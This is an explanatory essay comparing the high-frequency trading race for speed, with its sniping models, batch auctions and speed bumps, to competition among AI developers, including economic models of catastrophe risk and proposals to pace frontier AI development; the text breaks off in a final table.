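# High-frequency trading's race for speed as an analogy for the AI race

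## The race for speed in trading and the case for batch auctions

High-frequency trading is the buying and selling of shares, futures and other financial assets by computers that react to news within millionths of a second. Trading firms compete largely on speed, and over the past two decades they have spent heavily on cables, radio links and special chips to reach exchanges slightly before their rivals. This race is now used as an analogy for competition between AI companies, based on two separate arguments. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), the economists Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that the race in trading is wasteful, that the rules of the exchange cause it, and that changing those rules would end it. Drawing on the example of automated trading, the defence analyst Paul Scharre warned in *Army of None* (2018) that fast machines acting on each other could start a "flash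 war", a conflict that automated systems escalate faster than people can intervene.

### How an exchange handles orders

Most exchanges run a continuous limit order book. A trader sends an order to buy or sell a given quantity at a given price or better. If the order matches an offer already in the book, the exchange fills it at once; otherwise the order waits in the book. The exchange's computer processes traders' messages one at a time, in order of arrival. A trader can cancel a waiting order at any time, but the cancellation joins the same queue as new orders.

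Many of the standing offers come from liquidity providers, firms that post offers both to buy and to sell and earn the gap between the two prices. A provider might offer to buy a share at $99.98 and to sell it at $100.02. The bid-ask spread is the gap between the highest price buyers offer and the lowest price sellers ask, here 4 cents. An investor who wants to trade immediately pays half the spread, 2 cents, on top of what the share is worth.

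The provider can lose money when news changes the share's value. Suppose news makes the share worth $100.10. The provider's offer to sell at $100.02 is now 8 cents too cheap, and anyone can take it until the provider cancels it. Taking an out-of-date offer before its owner can cancel it is called sniping. Whether the sniper succeeds depends on both traders' latency, the delay between an event and a trader's reaction reaching the exchange.

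Firms spend a great deal to cut that delay. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a fibre-optic cable between Chicago, where futures on the S&P 500 share index trade, and the New York area, where a fund holding the same 500 shares trades. The cable cost about $300 million, ran in a nearly straight line, and cut the round trip for a signal from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon made it obsolete, because radio waves travel faster through air than light does through glass. Using trading records, Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest (2013) found in *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York* that the one-way time fell by 3 milliseconds between April 2010 and August 2012. They estimated the cost at more than $500 million for construction and five years of operation. The cable itself cut the one-way time by about 1.5 milliseconds.

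### The sniping model

Budish and colleagues used a deliberately simple model to explain why anyone would pay $300 million for 3 milliseconds. The model has one asset, and a public signal shows everyone its value. Investors arrive at random, at an average rate of λ_invest per second, and each needs to buy or sell one unit immediately. The asset's value jumps by an amount J at random times, on average λ_jump times per second. Nobody has private information, whereas in the classic theories of the spread, providers charge for the risk of dealing with someone who knows more than they do.

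N trading firms each pay c_speed per second for the fastest technology. One of them acts as liquidity provider, offering to buy at s/2 below the asset's value and sell at s/2 above it, where s is the spread. When the value jumps by an amount J greater than s/2, one of these offers is out of date and worth J − s/2 to whoever takes it. The provider sends a cancellation, and the other N−1 firms send orders to snipe the offer. All N messages leave at the same instant and travel equally fast, but the exchange processes them one at a time. Each has a 1/N chance of being first, so the provider is sniped with probability (N−1)/N. With ten firms, that happens nine times in ten.

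Now for the money. Call the amount at stake per second the prize: the rate of jumps, times the chance that a jump exceeds s/2, times the average profit when it does. A sniper wins the prize one time in N. The provider collects s/2 from each investor and loses the prize (N−1) times in N. Any firm can take either role, so in equilibrium both must pay the same, and that happens only when the provider's income from investors equals the prize. Firms also keep entering until a 1/N share of the prize just covers the cost of speed. Putting the two conditions together, with N* for the number of firms at which entry stops:

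λ_invest · s/2 = λ_jump · Pr(J > s/2) · E(J − s/2 | J > s/2) = N* · c_speed

The amount investors pay through the spread equals the prize for being fastest, which equals the industry's total spending on speed, so investors end up paying for the whole race.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that four investors arrive each second and the value jumps by 10 cents once a second. If the half-spread is h cents, investors pay 4h cents a second and a successful sniper gains 10 − h. In equilibrium 4h = 10 − h, so the half-spread is 2 cents and the prize is 8 cents a second. If speed costs each firm 1 cent a second, eight firms enter. On average, the provider takes 8 cents a second from investors, loses 7 to snipers and spends 1 on speed, while each of the seven snipers wins 1 cent and spends it on speed. If cheaper technology cuts the cost of speed to half a cent, sixteen firms enter, but total spending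 is still 8 cents a second and investors still pay a half-spread of 2 cents.

The firms themselves are in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if none had. With only four firms in the market, before new entrants have competed away the profit, each wins 2 cents a second if all keep their old equipment. A firm that alone pays a cent a second for speed wins every race and clears 7 cents. If all four pay, each again wins a quarter of the races and clears 1 cent. A firm that stays slow while the others are fast gets nothing. All four therefore pay, and each makes 1 cent a second instead of 2.

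Competition can't wear this opportunity away, though we would normally expect it to. In the equation, the size of the prize depends on how often and how far the value jumps and on how many investors come to trade. It doesn't depend on how fast the firms are or how much it costs them to get faster, so the stakes are the same whether they race in milliseconds or microseconds.

### Measuring the race

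If this is right, trading opportunities should get shorter as firms get faster, but remain just as profitable. Budish and colleagues tested this on the S&P 500 futures and fund that the Chicago–New York cable served, using exchange records from 2005 to 2011. The two prices move together almost perfectly over an hour or a day, but the correlation breaks down over a millisecond, briefly letting a trader buy one and sell the other at a sure profit. The median duration of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, while the median profit per unit traded stayed near 0.08 index points. The total available profit averaged about $75 million a year. It rose and fell with market volatility and showed no sign of being competed away.

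This is only one pair of assets, chosen because the link between them is so mechanical, so it can't be used to estimate how much sniping happens in markets generally. Ordinary exchange records are little help, because an order that arrives too late to snipe, or a cancellation that arrives too late to save an offer, leaves no trace in the order book. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) instead used the London Stock Exchange's complete message traffic, including failed attempts, which Britain's financial regulator had obtained using its legal powers. The data contained 2.2 billion messages covering the 350 largest listed companies over 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015. They counted a race whenever at least two participants went for the same offer almost simultaneously and at least one succeeded and one failed.

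The researchers found about one race per minute for each of the hundred largest shares. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. According to *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, the average race was worth only about £2, but there were roughly 71,000 a day, and they made up about 20% of all trading volume. Six firms accounted for over 80% of the wins and over 80% of the losses.

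In the original model, fast firms post all the offers, but in London, firms outside the top six supplied 58% of the liquidity that snipers took in races. These firms tried to cancel their offers about 8% of the time, compared with 35% for the top six. Much of the activity therefore consists of a few very fast firms taking from slower ones, and the word "race" somewhat overstates how much the slower firms compete. Aquilina and colleagues show that the model also has an equilibrium of this kind, with the same spread, so its economics still holds.

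The sums at stake come to roughly $5 billion a year when scaled up to share markets worldwide. This figure is less certain than the London ones because it applies a British rate to other countries' trading volumes without adjusting for how their markets differ, and it leaves out futures, currencies and bonds. It also depends on how close together two messages must arrive to count as racing. Races make up 10% of London volume with a window of 50 microseconds and 44% with a window of 3 milliseconds, and the corresponding global range is $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. "Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" describes the cost as too small for ordinary households to worry about in their savings decisions, though large investors would notice it.

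### Frequent batch auctions

Budish and colleagues argued that processing messages one at a time creates the prize for speed, and proposed frequent batch auctions instead. The exchange divides the day into short intervals, such as a tenth of a second. During each interval, it collects orders and cancellations without revealing them. At the end, it calculates the single price at which supply meets demand and fills all matching orders at that price. Orders that arrive early in the interval get no priority over those that arrive late.

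The remedy has two parts, discrete time and the auction. Discrete time removes most of the value of a small lead. Suppose a fast firm reacts to news sooner than the liquidity provider by an amount δ, and the exchange holds an auction every τ. If the news breaks early in the interval, both have time to act before the auction, so the provider withdraws or reprices its offer. The lead matters only when the news comes so late that the fast firm can meet the deadline and the provider cannot. That window has length δ, so news arriving at a random time falls into it with probability δ/τ. With an interval of 100 milliseconds, a lead of 100 microseconds matters for one piece of news in a thousand. In the invented market above, the only firm to buy speed could then expect to gain at most a thousandth of a 10-cent jump each second, or 0.01 cents, while speed costs one cent.

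Discrete time alone would not be enough, though. If an exchange collected messages for a tenth of a second and then processed them one by one in random order, a provider facing seven snipers would have its cancellation processed first only one time in eight, even if all eight firms reacted in time. Firms would also have an incentive to send the same order many times to improve their chances of being early in the queue. And if the exchange processed the batch in order of arrival, the race for speed would continue.

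The auction adds competition on price. In the earlier example, the provider is offering to sell at $100.02 when the share is worth $100.10. If the news comes too late for the provider to cancel, several fast firms will bid for the share. A bid of $100.05 loses to one of $100.06, which loses to one of $100.07, and so the firms push the price up to about $100.10, leaving themselves almost no profit from being fast. Since everyone trades at the auction's single price, the provider sells at roughly what the share is worth and loses almost nothing.

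In the bare model, this removes the provider's only cost, so the spread disappears. Real providers also risk losing money to better-informed traders, so the gain would be smaller. Aquilina and colleagues divide the profits from the London races by what investors paid through the spread outside those races. From this ratio, they estimate that ending sniping would cut the cost of liquidity by 17%, with a range of 7% to 42% depending on what counts as a race.

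Batch auctions make investors wait. An order sits until the next auction, for 50 milliseconds on average if the interval is a tenth of a second, and meanwhile the investor does not know at what price it will trade or whether it will trade. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) treats this forced waiting and uncertainty as welfare costs in their own right. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the total cost as U-shaped, because prices go stale if the interval is long and some sniping remains if it is very short. Jusselin and colleagues used data from the European exchange Euronext to look for the interval with the lowest total cost, and concluded, as *Optimal Rebate Design* (2025) reports, that auctions often do better than order books.

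Several European venues run periodic batch auctions alongside continuous trading, and their business grew between 2022 and 2025. The main exchanges have kept the continuous book and earn money by selling speed on it, as *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) notes. Speed is still a selling point. When the Chicago exchange operator CME tested a version of its trading platform in the cloud, *CME achieves ultra-low latency in Globex cloud migration test* (Bulusu, 2026) reported that round trips had become faster.

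### The defence of speed

*Rationalizing Latency Competition in High-Frequency Trading* is one of the fuller arguments that the race is not a waste, though it comes from Headlands Tech, a trading firm with an obvious interest in the matter. Its main argument is that faster hedging lets providers offer better prices. A provider that buys S&P 500 futures in Chicago wants to sell the matching fund in New York at once, to get rid of the risk. If buyers are bidding $100 for the fund, the provider can safely bid $99.99 for the equivalent in futures. But if its order takes long to reach New York, that bid may be gone, so the provider will bid only $99.98 to protect itself. On this view, a standing offer is like an option that the provider gives away, and the less time the option has to run, the less it costs. By the standard option-pricing formula, halving the time cuts the cost by about 30%.

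*High-Frequency Trading Is Good*, a guest essay by the pseudonymous Sichuan Mala, makes the same case. Both essays cite research from Canada in which spreads narrowed by about 0.8 basis points (hundredths of a percent) when high-frequency firms entered the market.

Budish and colleagues reply that computerised trading is separate from the speed race. Computers replaced slow, expensive human dealers and greatly improved liquidity, and batch auctions would leave the computers in place. The dispute is over what the last few microseconds add. Aquilina and colleagues point out that most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms had begun to count in microseconds, which weakens the defence of the race. The Canadian result concerns the arrival of computerised firms, not those firms getting faster. The option argument also has a gap, because it is based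 on the provider's own latency. A provider's exposure to sniping depends on its latency relative to the snipers', and they have been buying the same equipment. The remaining argument for speed is hedging, where absolute speed does help and which the basic model leaves out. Headlands Tech holds that this benefit continues down to 10 microseconds, because prices move in bursts, but offers no measurement of it.

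The defenders also claim that fast trading improves prices. Fast traders carry a change in one market to all the related ones, so prices agree sooner and, according to Headlands Tech, errors have less time to pass back and forth between continents. Others suspect the opposite because of the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Sichuan Mala uses the way prices follow one another across markets to object to the model itself. When a large buyer pushes up the futures price in Chicago, the objection goes, the trade itself is the news, with no outside event before it. The fund in New York therefore has to follow with some delay under any rules, and the "cost" that the economists measured may not be a cost. But the model needs only a signal that many firms see at about the same time, and a trade on the Chicago exchange is such a signal. Under batch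 auctions, prices would still follow it, up to a tenth of a second later, and the provider in New York would usually have time to change its offer before the auction.

The evidence from Taiwan is harder to dismiss. When its stock exchange switched from auctions every five seconds to continuous trading, spreads narrowed, the quantity on offer more than doubled, and volatility fell by 18%. Sichuan Mala takes these figures from Citadel, which is also a trading firm, though that alone does not make them wrong. They are evidence against a five-second auction, which is fifty times longer than the one Budish and colleagues suggested and may well be on the bad side of the U. The same essay raises a practical difficulty that shorter intervals would not solve. If one market batches its orders while the markets used for hedging trade continuously or batch at different moments, hedging becomes riskier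 and liquidity providers will charge for that risk.

Lastly, the defenders say that the spending limits itself because fast technology is expensive, returns diminish, and firms that overspend learn from it. Several trading firms lost money on the Chicago–New York fibre, and Headlands Tech excuses them by saying they could not know how many rivals were building or how soon microwave would arrive. Spending is also limited in the model, since no firm enters once its share of the prize falls below the cost of speed, but firms together spend up to the full value of the prize. When the fibre stopped being the fastest route, firms spent on microwave towers instead.

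## Whether AI developers are in the same kind of race

Few people have explicitly compared the speed race in trading with the race in AI. The clearest case is *How the Speed of a Trade Got Down to Nearly the Speed of Light* (2026), a March episode of the podcast Odd Lots. Its guest was Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who wrote a book on high-frequency trading and now studies AI. MacKenzie talked about diminishing returns in AI, but did not say that the two races were alike. According to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, a model's intelligence grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources put into it. On such a curve, raising spending from $10 billion to $100 billion brings only as much improvement as raising it from $1 billion to $10 billion. MacKenzie asked how far along the curve developers will go, and whether they can decide to stop.

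Joe Weisenthal, one of the hosts, drew the parallel. He said that in both trading and AI, the economics may look worse with each round of spending, but a firm still can't let itself fall behind. Tracy Alloway, the other host, attributed this to people treating everything in AI as existential. Weisenthal replied that trading is existential too, though only for the firm.

An unsigned essay, *The HFT Economy*, goes further and describes the rapid copying of AI products as "latency arbitrage applied to product development", using another name for sniping. When OpenAI launched its research assistant Deep Research in February 2025, Hugging Face had an open-source version within a day, which scored 55% on a test where the original scored 67%. The essay uses the term loosely, because a sniper takes money from whoever posted the old offer, while a copied product gives users a second version to choose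 from. No published source seems to compare the two races feature by feature, so the comparison that follows rests only on separate facts about each.

### Six features of the two races

The prize in trading is limited. MacKenzie put it at single-digit billions of dollars a year, so a firm that spent $50 billion on speed could never earn it back. In AI the prize grows with progress, because a more capable model can do work that a weaker one can't, and nobody knows where that growth ends. *AI's Scale* (MacKenzie, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the world will spend $2.9 trillion on data centres between 2025 and 2028. The article suggests two motives for spending so much despite diminishing returns. One is a widespread belief that the winner takes all, so that even a slightly better model brings a disproportionate reward, a situation trading firms know well. The other is the hope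 that small improvements will suddenly add up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no counterpart in trading.

Speed also creates more value in AI than in trading. When a trading firm reacts a microsecond sooner, the main effect is that it takes the out-of-date offer before a rival can. When a developer finishes a useful model six months sooner, its users get six more months of use. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* predicts that most of that surplus will go to hardware suppliers and the businesses that use the models, rather than to the developers. But part of what a developer gains from speed is still purely a transfer, since some of its customers would otherwise have gone to a rival with a similar model.

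Trading races are so frequent that a firm that loses one can try again almost immediately. AI races also repeat, but more slowly. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), writes that developers recoup much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. AI races may not keep repeating, however. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, a LessWrong essay, argues that the first developer to automate AI research could use its better research tools to pull ahead in every other area as well. In the sniping model, by contrast, winning one race does not improve a firm's chances in the next.

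Investors pay for the trading race through slightly wider spreads. The AI race puts far more at stake for people outside the industry. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the value of roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI. The AI race also harms the environment. MacKenzie describes a single gas-fired plant, being built in Pennsylvania largely to meet demand from data centres, that will generate more electricity than Scotland uses at its winter peak.

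An exchange can also settle arguments about speed, which nobody can do in AI. Traders once drilled holes through walls to shorten the cable to the exchange's computer. The major exchanges now coil the cables in their data centres so that every firm's is the same length. According to Lawfare, the AI developer Anthropic acknowledges that no institution has the authority and technical ability to decide when a model is too dangerous to build. Mark, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes creating one modelled on stock exchanges, with a board seat for each developer, independent directors, and a government agency to supervise it. Such a body would still lack an exchange's main advantage, that every order has to pass through the exchange's own computer, because AI research happens inside each developer's data centres.

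The last difference is the most serious. A liquidity provider that loses a race loses a few cents, and a firm that keeps losing may go out of business. If an AI developer loses control of a dangerous system, the harm reaches its rivals, its customers and people who had nothing to do with AI, and finishing first does not protect a developer from it.

### A contest with a shared risk

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a race among three AI developers in which a catastrophe at any one of them destroys the business of all three. The race takes place during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. If they avoid a catastrophe, each keeps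 a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3B. Finishing early makes a developer more likely to win the prize but does not guarantee it. A developer with a one-year lead over two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

Slowing down reduces risk by giving developers more time for safety research, so they know more when they reach each new level of capability. But it also adds risk, because they spend more months running dangerous models. With Gan's numbers, the first effect is larger over the relevant range. If developers learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add risk, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down.

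Gan measures risk as a cumulative hazard H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). Suppose that one month's delay by all N developers would lower H by V. A developer that delays alone lowers it by only V/N. It also gets its money later, at a cost of r, the monthly discount rate, and its odds of winning the prize get worse. That second loss is κ(N − 1)π/N, where κ is the effect of a month's lead on the odds and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. Multiplying through by N, a developer accepts the delay only if

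V ≥ N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

Under a common rule, all developers slow together, so none loses ground and the whole reduction in hazard counts. The condition is then just V ≥ r. Gan sets r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at a half. With three developers, a month's delay must cut the hazard by about 0.083 for a racing developer to accept it, but by only 0.0025 under the common rule. The first threshold is 33 times the second.

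| Case in Gan's model | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A lottery awards the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The lottery case removes the contest but leaves each developer counting only a third of the risk that its own research adds. Removing the contest in this way closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between the race and the common rule, or 91% of the gap. The contest accounts for less of the gap if developers first count all the risk from their own research. When they do so but still compete for the prize, they spend 3.1% on research and the probability of catastrophe is 33%. Removing the contest from there closes only 39% of the original gap.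 The order matters because the contest and the undercounting of risk multiply each other's effects. A developer that counts a third of its risk will accept three times as much of it for any given gain, including a better chance at the prize. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

These figures are illustrative. The 75% and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing developers would spend 50% on research. The 18-month race is therefore an assumption. The model produces the 69 months and the division between the two forces, and both depend on the inputs. At a 25% probability of catastrophe, Gan's lower case, the common rule brings the risk down to 3.8%, and the contest accounts for 44% of the gap on average, so the uncounted risk matters more. Below about 12%, no value of κ produces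 that 50%, because developers would spend more than half their computing power on research even with no prize to race for. Discounting alone would outweigh the small part of the risk they count. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, though for AI in general and not for a takeoff at full speed.

Gan's common rule maximises the developers' joint payoff. It leaves out what the public would gain from better AI and what it would lose in a catastrophe, so 69 months is not a recommendation either.

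The result on restraint by one developer is easier to apply to the real industry. If one of the three slows to the common-rule pace alone, its rivals only cut the share of computing power they spend on research from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, which achieves about a quarter of the improvement that a rule binding all three would bring. Developers say roughly the same about acting alone. Anthropic says a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is", and Fortune (2026) reports that developers want government-backed rules that apply to all of them at once. In the model, one developer's restraint still reduces the risk somewhat because its own systems become less dangerous, whereas a trading firm that gives up on speed does nothing for investors because the others go on sniping.

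The number of competitors also affects the two races differently. In the sniping model, extra firms divide the same prize, and total spending does not change. In Gan's model, two developers would spend 11% on research and face a 53% risk, while four would spend 95%, the most the model allows, and face an 81% risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a critical number of firms above which all of them race, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

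### Open publication and batch auctions

Gan finds that one way to get the slow pace without limiting speed is for every developer to publish all its findings on capabilities at once. All of them would then work from the same frontier, so research would not improve any developer's odds of winning. It would advance everyone's models together, adding risk and saving time for the whole industry in the same proportion, so each developer would weigh risk against time as under the common rule.

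Frequent batch auctions work much like immediate publication, although Gan does not make the comparison. Batching makes a lead of a few microseconds nearly worthless, and immediate publication would do the same to a lead in research, without forbidding anyone to be fast. But the auction interval has to be long compared with the fastest firm's lead, while the delay before publication has to be very short, because a developer that publishes three months late keeps a three-month lead.

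Compliance is also much harder to secure. Traders on an exchange can't get around the batch, but a developer can keep its best findings to itself, which would bring back part of the race. Gan's model also leaves out the fact that published findings would reach foreign competitors. The LessWrong essay proposes a narrower rule, under which a developer that uses a new model internally must let researchers at rival companies use it too. A company with the best coding model could then no longer use it to outdo the others at everything else, and rivals would have reason to let that company pay to build the next one. The essay concedes that this would probably speed up progress at first by bringing stragglers back into contention. In Gan's model, extra contenders with private research make the race faster, so a sharing rule that developers only partly followed could do harm.

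### The objection that AI is not a race

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, questions on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet whether AI companies' incentives are those of a race. Companies may race even when racing doesn't serve their interests. Grace writes that chess champions can play each other hard, but they are not in a chess tournament if all the prizes are for checkers. Grace also compares AI to a series of Trojan horses, which rival cities hurry to drag through their gates without knowing whether they hold treasure or enemy soldiers. People use the race to justify endangering others and to dismiss coordination as hopeless, but both arguments require the incentives to be those of a race. *Against racing to AGI*, which presents a paper written with Leonard Dung, likewise holds that the case for racing out of self-interest underestimates the risks and overestimates the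 private benefits.

Gan's model can't be used to rebut Grace. Gan sets the strength of the contest by assuming that developers spend half their computing power on research because it is in their interest, and Grace doubts that it is. If a head start improved the odds of winning half as much, the same developers would spend only 8% of their computing power on research.

A reader commenting on *AI as a Trojan horse race* argues that a dangerous AI would harm everyone, not only the company that built it. If a rival's AI turns out badly, a company suffers whether or not it raced, and if it turns out well, the rival wins. The company might therefore as well race. That conclusion holds only if the company's own racing adds no danger. In Gan's model, racing does add danger, and developers slow down if competition between them is weak enough.

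Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, object on different grounds, mainly to talk of a race between the United States and China. They argue that AI, unlike a race, has no finish line. Knowledge also leaks to competitors, so the leader's advances help its pursuers advance too. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 and said little about its methods, yet the Chinese developer DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson see one possible exception, AI that improves itself, but they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow it down.

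These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will win AI permanently, but weaker reasons to doubt that there is a race, because trading has the same two features. MacKenzie says trading firms can always get a little closer to the speed of light without ever reaching zero delay, so their race has no finish line either. Rivals soon matched each new cable or radio link, and all of them kept paying. Leaks do shrink the reward for leading in AI. By Gan's formula, a four-month lead over two rivals who are level with each other raises a developer's chance of the prize only from 33% to 40%. But a lead of a few months may still be worth racing for if that is when a model earns back its cost.

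Companies may also race simply because they believe they are in a race. Arbel and Tokson call this a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. Each side takes the other's spending as proof that the contest is real. Trading leaves less room for this, since a firm can count its wins and losses every day and work out what a microsecond is worth. Nobody has yet won the AI prize, so developers have to guess how large it is and what their rivals believe about it. A developer that doubts the prize may still keep racing. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), many executives and researchers now regard the race as dangerous but think they can't safely slow it on their own.

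## Speed bumps on exchanges and proposals to slow AI development

Several exchanges have tried a milder remedy than batch auctions, called a speed bump, which deliberately delays incoming orders. Speed bumps are easy to introduce because they leave the continuous order book in place. Their effect on the reward for being first depends on whose orders they delay and whether those delays are all the same length.

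### Whose orders wait

The American exchange IEX delays every order and every cancellation by 350 microseconds. In the sniping model this changes nothing, because the snipers and the liquidity provider all arrive 350 microseconds later in the same sequence. The delay does protect one kind of order, whose price follows the best price on other exchanges. IEX's own computer updates those prices without the delay, so a sniper can't reach the orders while their prices are out of date. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (Khapko and Zoican, 2019) cites research by Hu in which spreads narrowed after regulators approved IEX as a national exchange.

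TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange, adds a random delay of 1 to 3 milliseconds only to orders that would trade against a standing offer. Providers can cancel their offers without delay. Since the London races were usually decided by 5 or 10 microseconds, a head start of at least a millisecond should let an alert provider cancel before being sniped nearly every time, which would remove most of the profit from sniping.

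But providers can use the same head start against ordinary investors. When a large investor buys on several exchanges at once, providers on TSX Alpha can see the trades on the other exchanges and withdraw their offers before the investor's order clears the delay. Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf found that liquidity across the market fell after TSX Alpha introduced the delay, while Anderson and colleagues found no direct effect on the spread. The exchange changed its fees at the same time, so both results are harder to interpret.

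The currency platform ParFX holds all orders for a random time. A firm that is a few microseconds ahead can easily get a longer delay than its rivals and lose, so a small lead is worth much less. One firm still wins the whole prize, though, and if each message gets its own delay, the design has much the same faults as processing a batch in random order.

Batch auctions reduce the advantage of speed more than any of these delays do, because being slightly faster rarely matters in them and, when it does, the fast firms still have to compete on price.

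### The laboratory experiment

Trading firms keep their spending on speed secret, so Khapko and Zoican studied speed bumps in a laboratory. In September 2019 they recruited 56 management students at the University of Toronto and put them in groups, mostly of three. In each round, a computer acting as liquidity provider left open an out-of-date offer worth 100 experimental coins. The first student to reach the offer won all 100 coins, unless the computer cancelled it first. The computer took 5 seconds on average to cancel.

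Before each round, every student received 10 or 20 coins to keep or to spend on speed. A student who spent nothing also took 5 seconds on average. Spending everything cut that to between half a second and 2 seconds, depending on the technology available to the group. The speed bumps averaged 1, 3 or 5 seconds. Some were fixed and some random, and some delayed the computer's cancellation as well as the students' orders.

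Without a speed bump, the students spent 75% of their coins on speed. With one, they spent the following shares:

| Who waits | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|
| Students and provider | 75% | 71% |
| Students only | 60% | 59% |

Delaying everyone made no statistically significant difference. Delaying only the students cut their spending by about a fifth, and each further 2 seconds of delay cut it by another 8%.

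The students cut their spending on speed by one fifth, which is less than the incentives would suggest. If a fixed delay Δ applies only to the snipers, the probability that the provider hasn't cancelled its offer by the end of the delay is e^(−λΔ), where λ is the provider's average rate of cancelling, here 0.2 per second. If rivals' speeds stay the same, the value of being faster shrinks by the same factor, to 82% with a 1-second delay, 55% with 3 seconds and 37% with 5. The average loss is 42%, and the students cut their spending by only about half as much. Khapko and Zoican point out that the students were also racing each other, and a head start for the provider doesn't end that race. On a real exchange, the provider's head start is very long compared with the time it needs to cancel, so the delay should remove more of the value of being faster than it did in the laboratory.

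Khapko and Zoican had predicted that a random delay for everyone would increase spending on speed. They argued that a trader has more reason to be fast if a rival's order might be held up longer. The students instead spent slightly less, and the prediction relies on a formula that is partly wrong. The formula is correct when a trader's own order is delayed longer than the rival's, but it overstates the trader's chance of winning when the rival's order is delayed longer. If two traders each need 5 seconds on average and one is delayed by an extra 5 seconds, the formula gives the other a 136% chance of winning, when the true figure is 82%. With the correct formula, and each trader equally likely to get the extra delay, a little more speed is worth about 26% less than it would be with equal delays. A separate model by Aoyagi, which Khapko and Zoican cite, also concludes that random delays can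 increase investment in speed, and this correction does not affect it.

Rain disrupts the microwave links between Chicago and New York, which reduces the advantage of the firms that use them. Shkilko and Sokolov, whom Khapko and Zoican cite, found that liquidity in real markets improves when this happens.

### Why exchanges keep the continuous book

Budish, Lee and Shim explain in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (2024) why no American exchange has won business by offering batch auctions, even if they are better for investors. An investor can trade the same share on any American exchange, and brokers look for the best price, so competition keeps trading fees very low. But only the exchange can sell space next to its computer and access to its fastest data feed. Fast firms need both on every exchange where they want to snipe or avoid being sniped, so exchanges collect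 part of the profits from sniping by selling them.

An exchange that switched to batch auctions would make the speed advantages it sells to traders nearly worthless. It could attract investors with better prices and charge them higher fees for a while, but if rivals copied the design, competition would push fees back down, and none of the exchanges would earn much from selling speed. A new exchange has no such income to lose, but it would have to pay startup costs and could expect established exchanges to copy it if it succeeded.

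In 2026, batch auctions are still secondary to continuous trading. Even the European ones rely heavily on the continuous market for their prices. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, the European regulator ESMA found in 2019 that 99.9% of the orders sent to them were tied to prices set elsewhere. About 80% traded at the midpoint of the continuous market's spread.

When Taiwan switched to continuous trading in 2020, liquidity and price efficiency clearly improved for small and medium-sized companies, but the largest companies' prices became only marginally more efficient. Fast traders took more of the gains, while individual investors in smaller shares lost more than before. Taiwan's experience is therefore weaker evidence against batching trades in the largest shares, where the London study found the most races.

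### Delays at AI companies

Exchanges impose a delay of 350 microseconds to change how traders compete; the time itself is of no use to anyone. Pacing, by contrast, means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than a developer could, and its supporters mainly want the time itself, so that safety research can catch up.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, announced two delays on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One postponed the pretraining of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, so that the company could better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints the passage, in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. He calls six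 weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

In the other delay, an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first, and let an agency extend the period. The delay is meant to keep AI from improving AI in a loop that people can't follow, and Amodei compares it to the control rod in a nuclear reactor.

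The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The effect is small because the company's other research continues during the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says the group's model probably understates the effect a little.

Waiting periods slow development more because they apply to each new AI model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate how much they would delay superintelligence. The table gives its results alongside median delays from Lifland.

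| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
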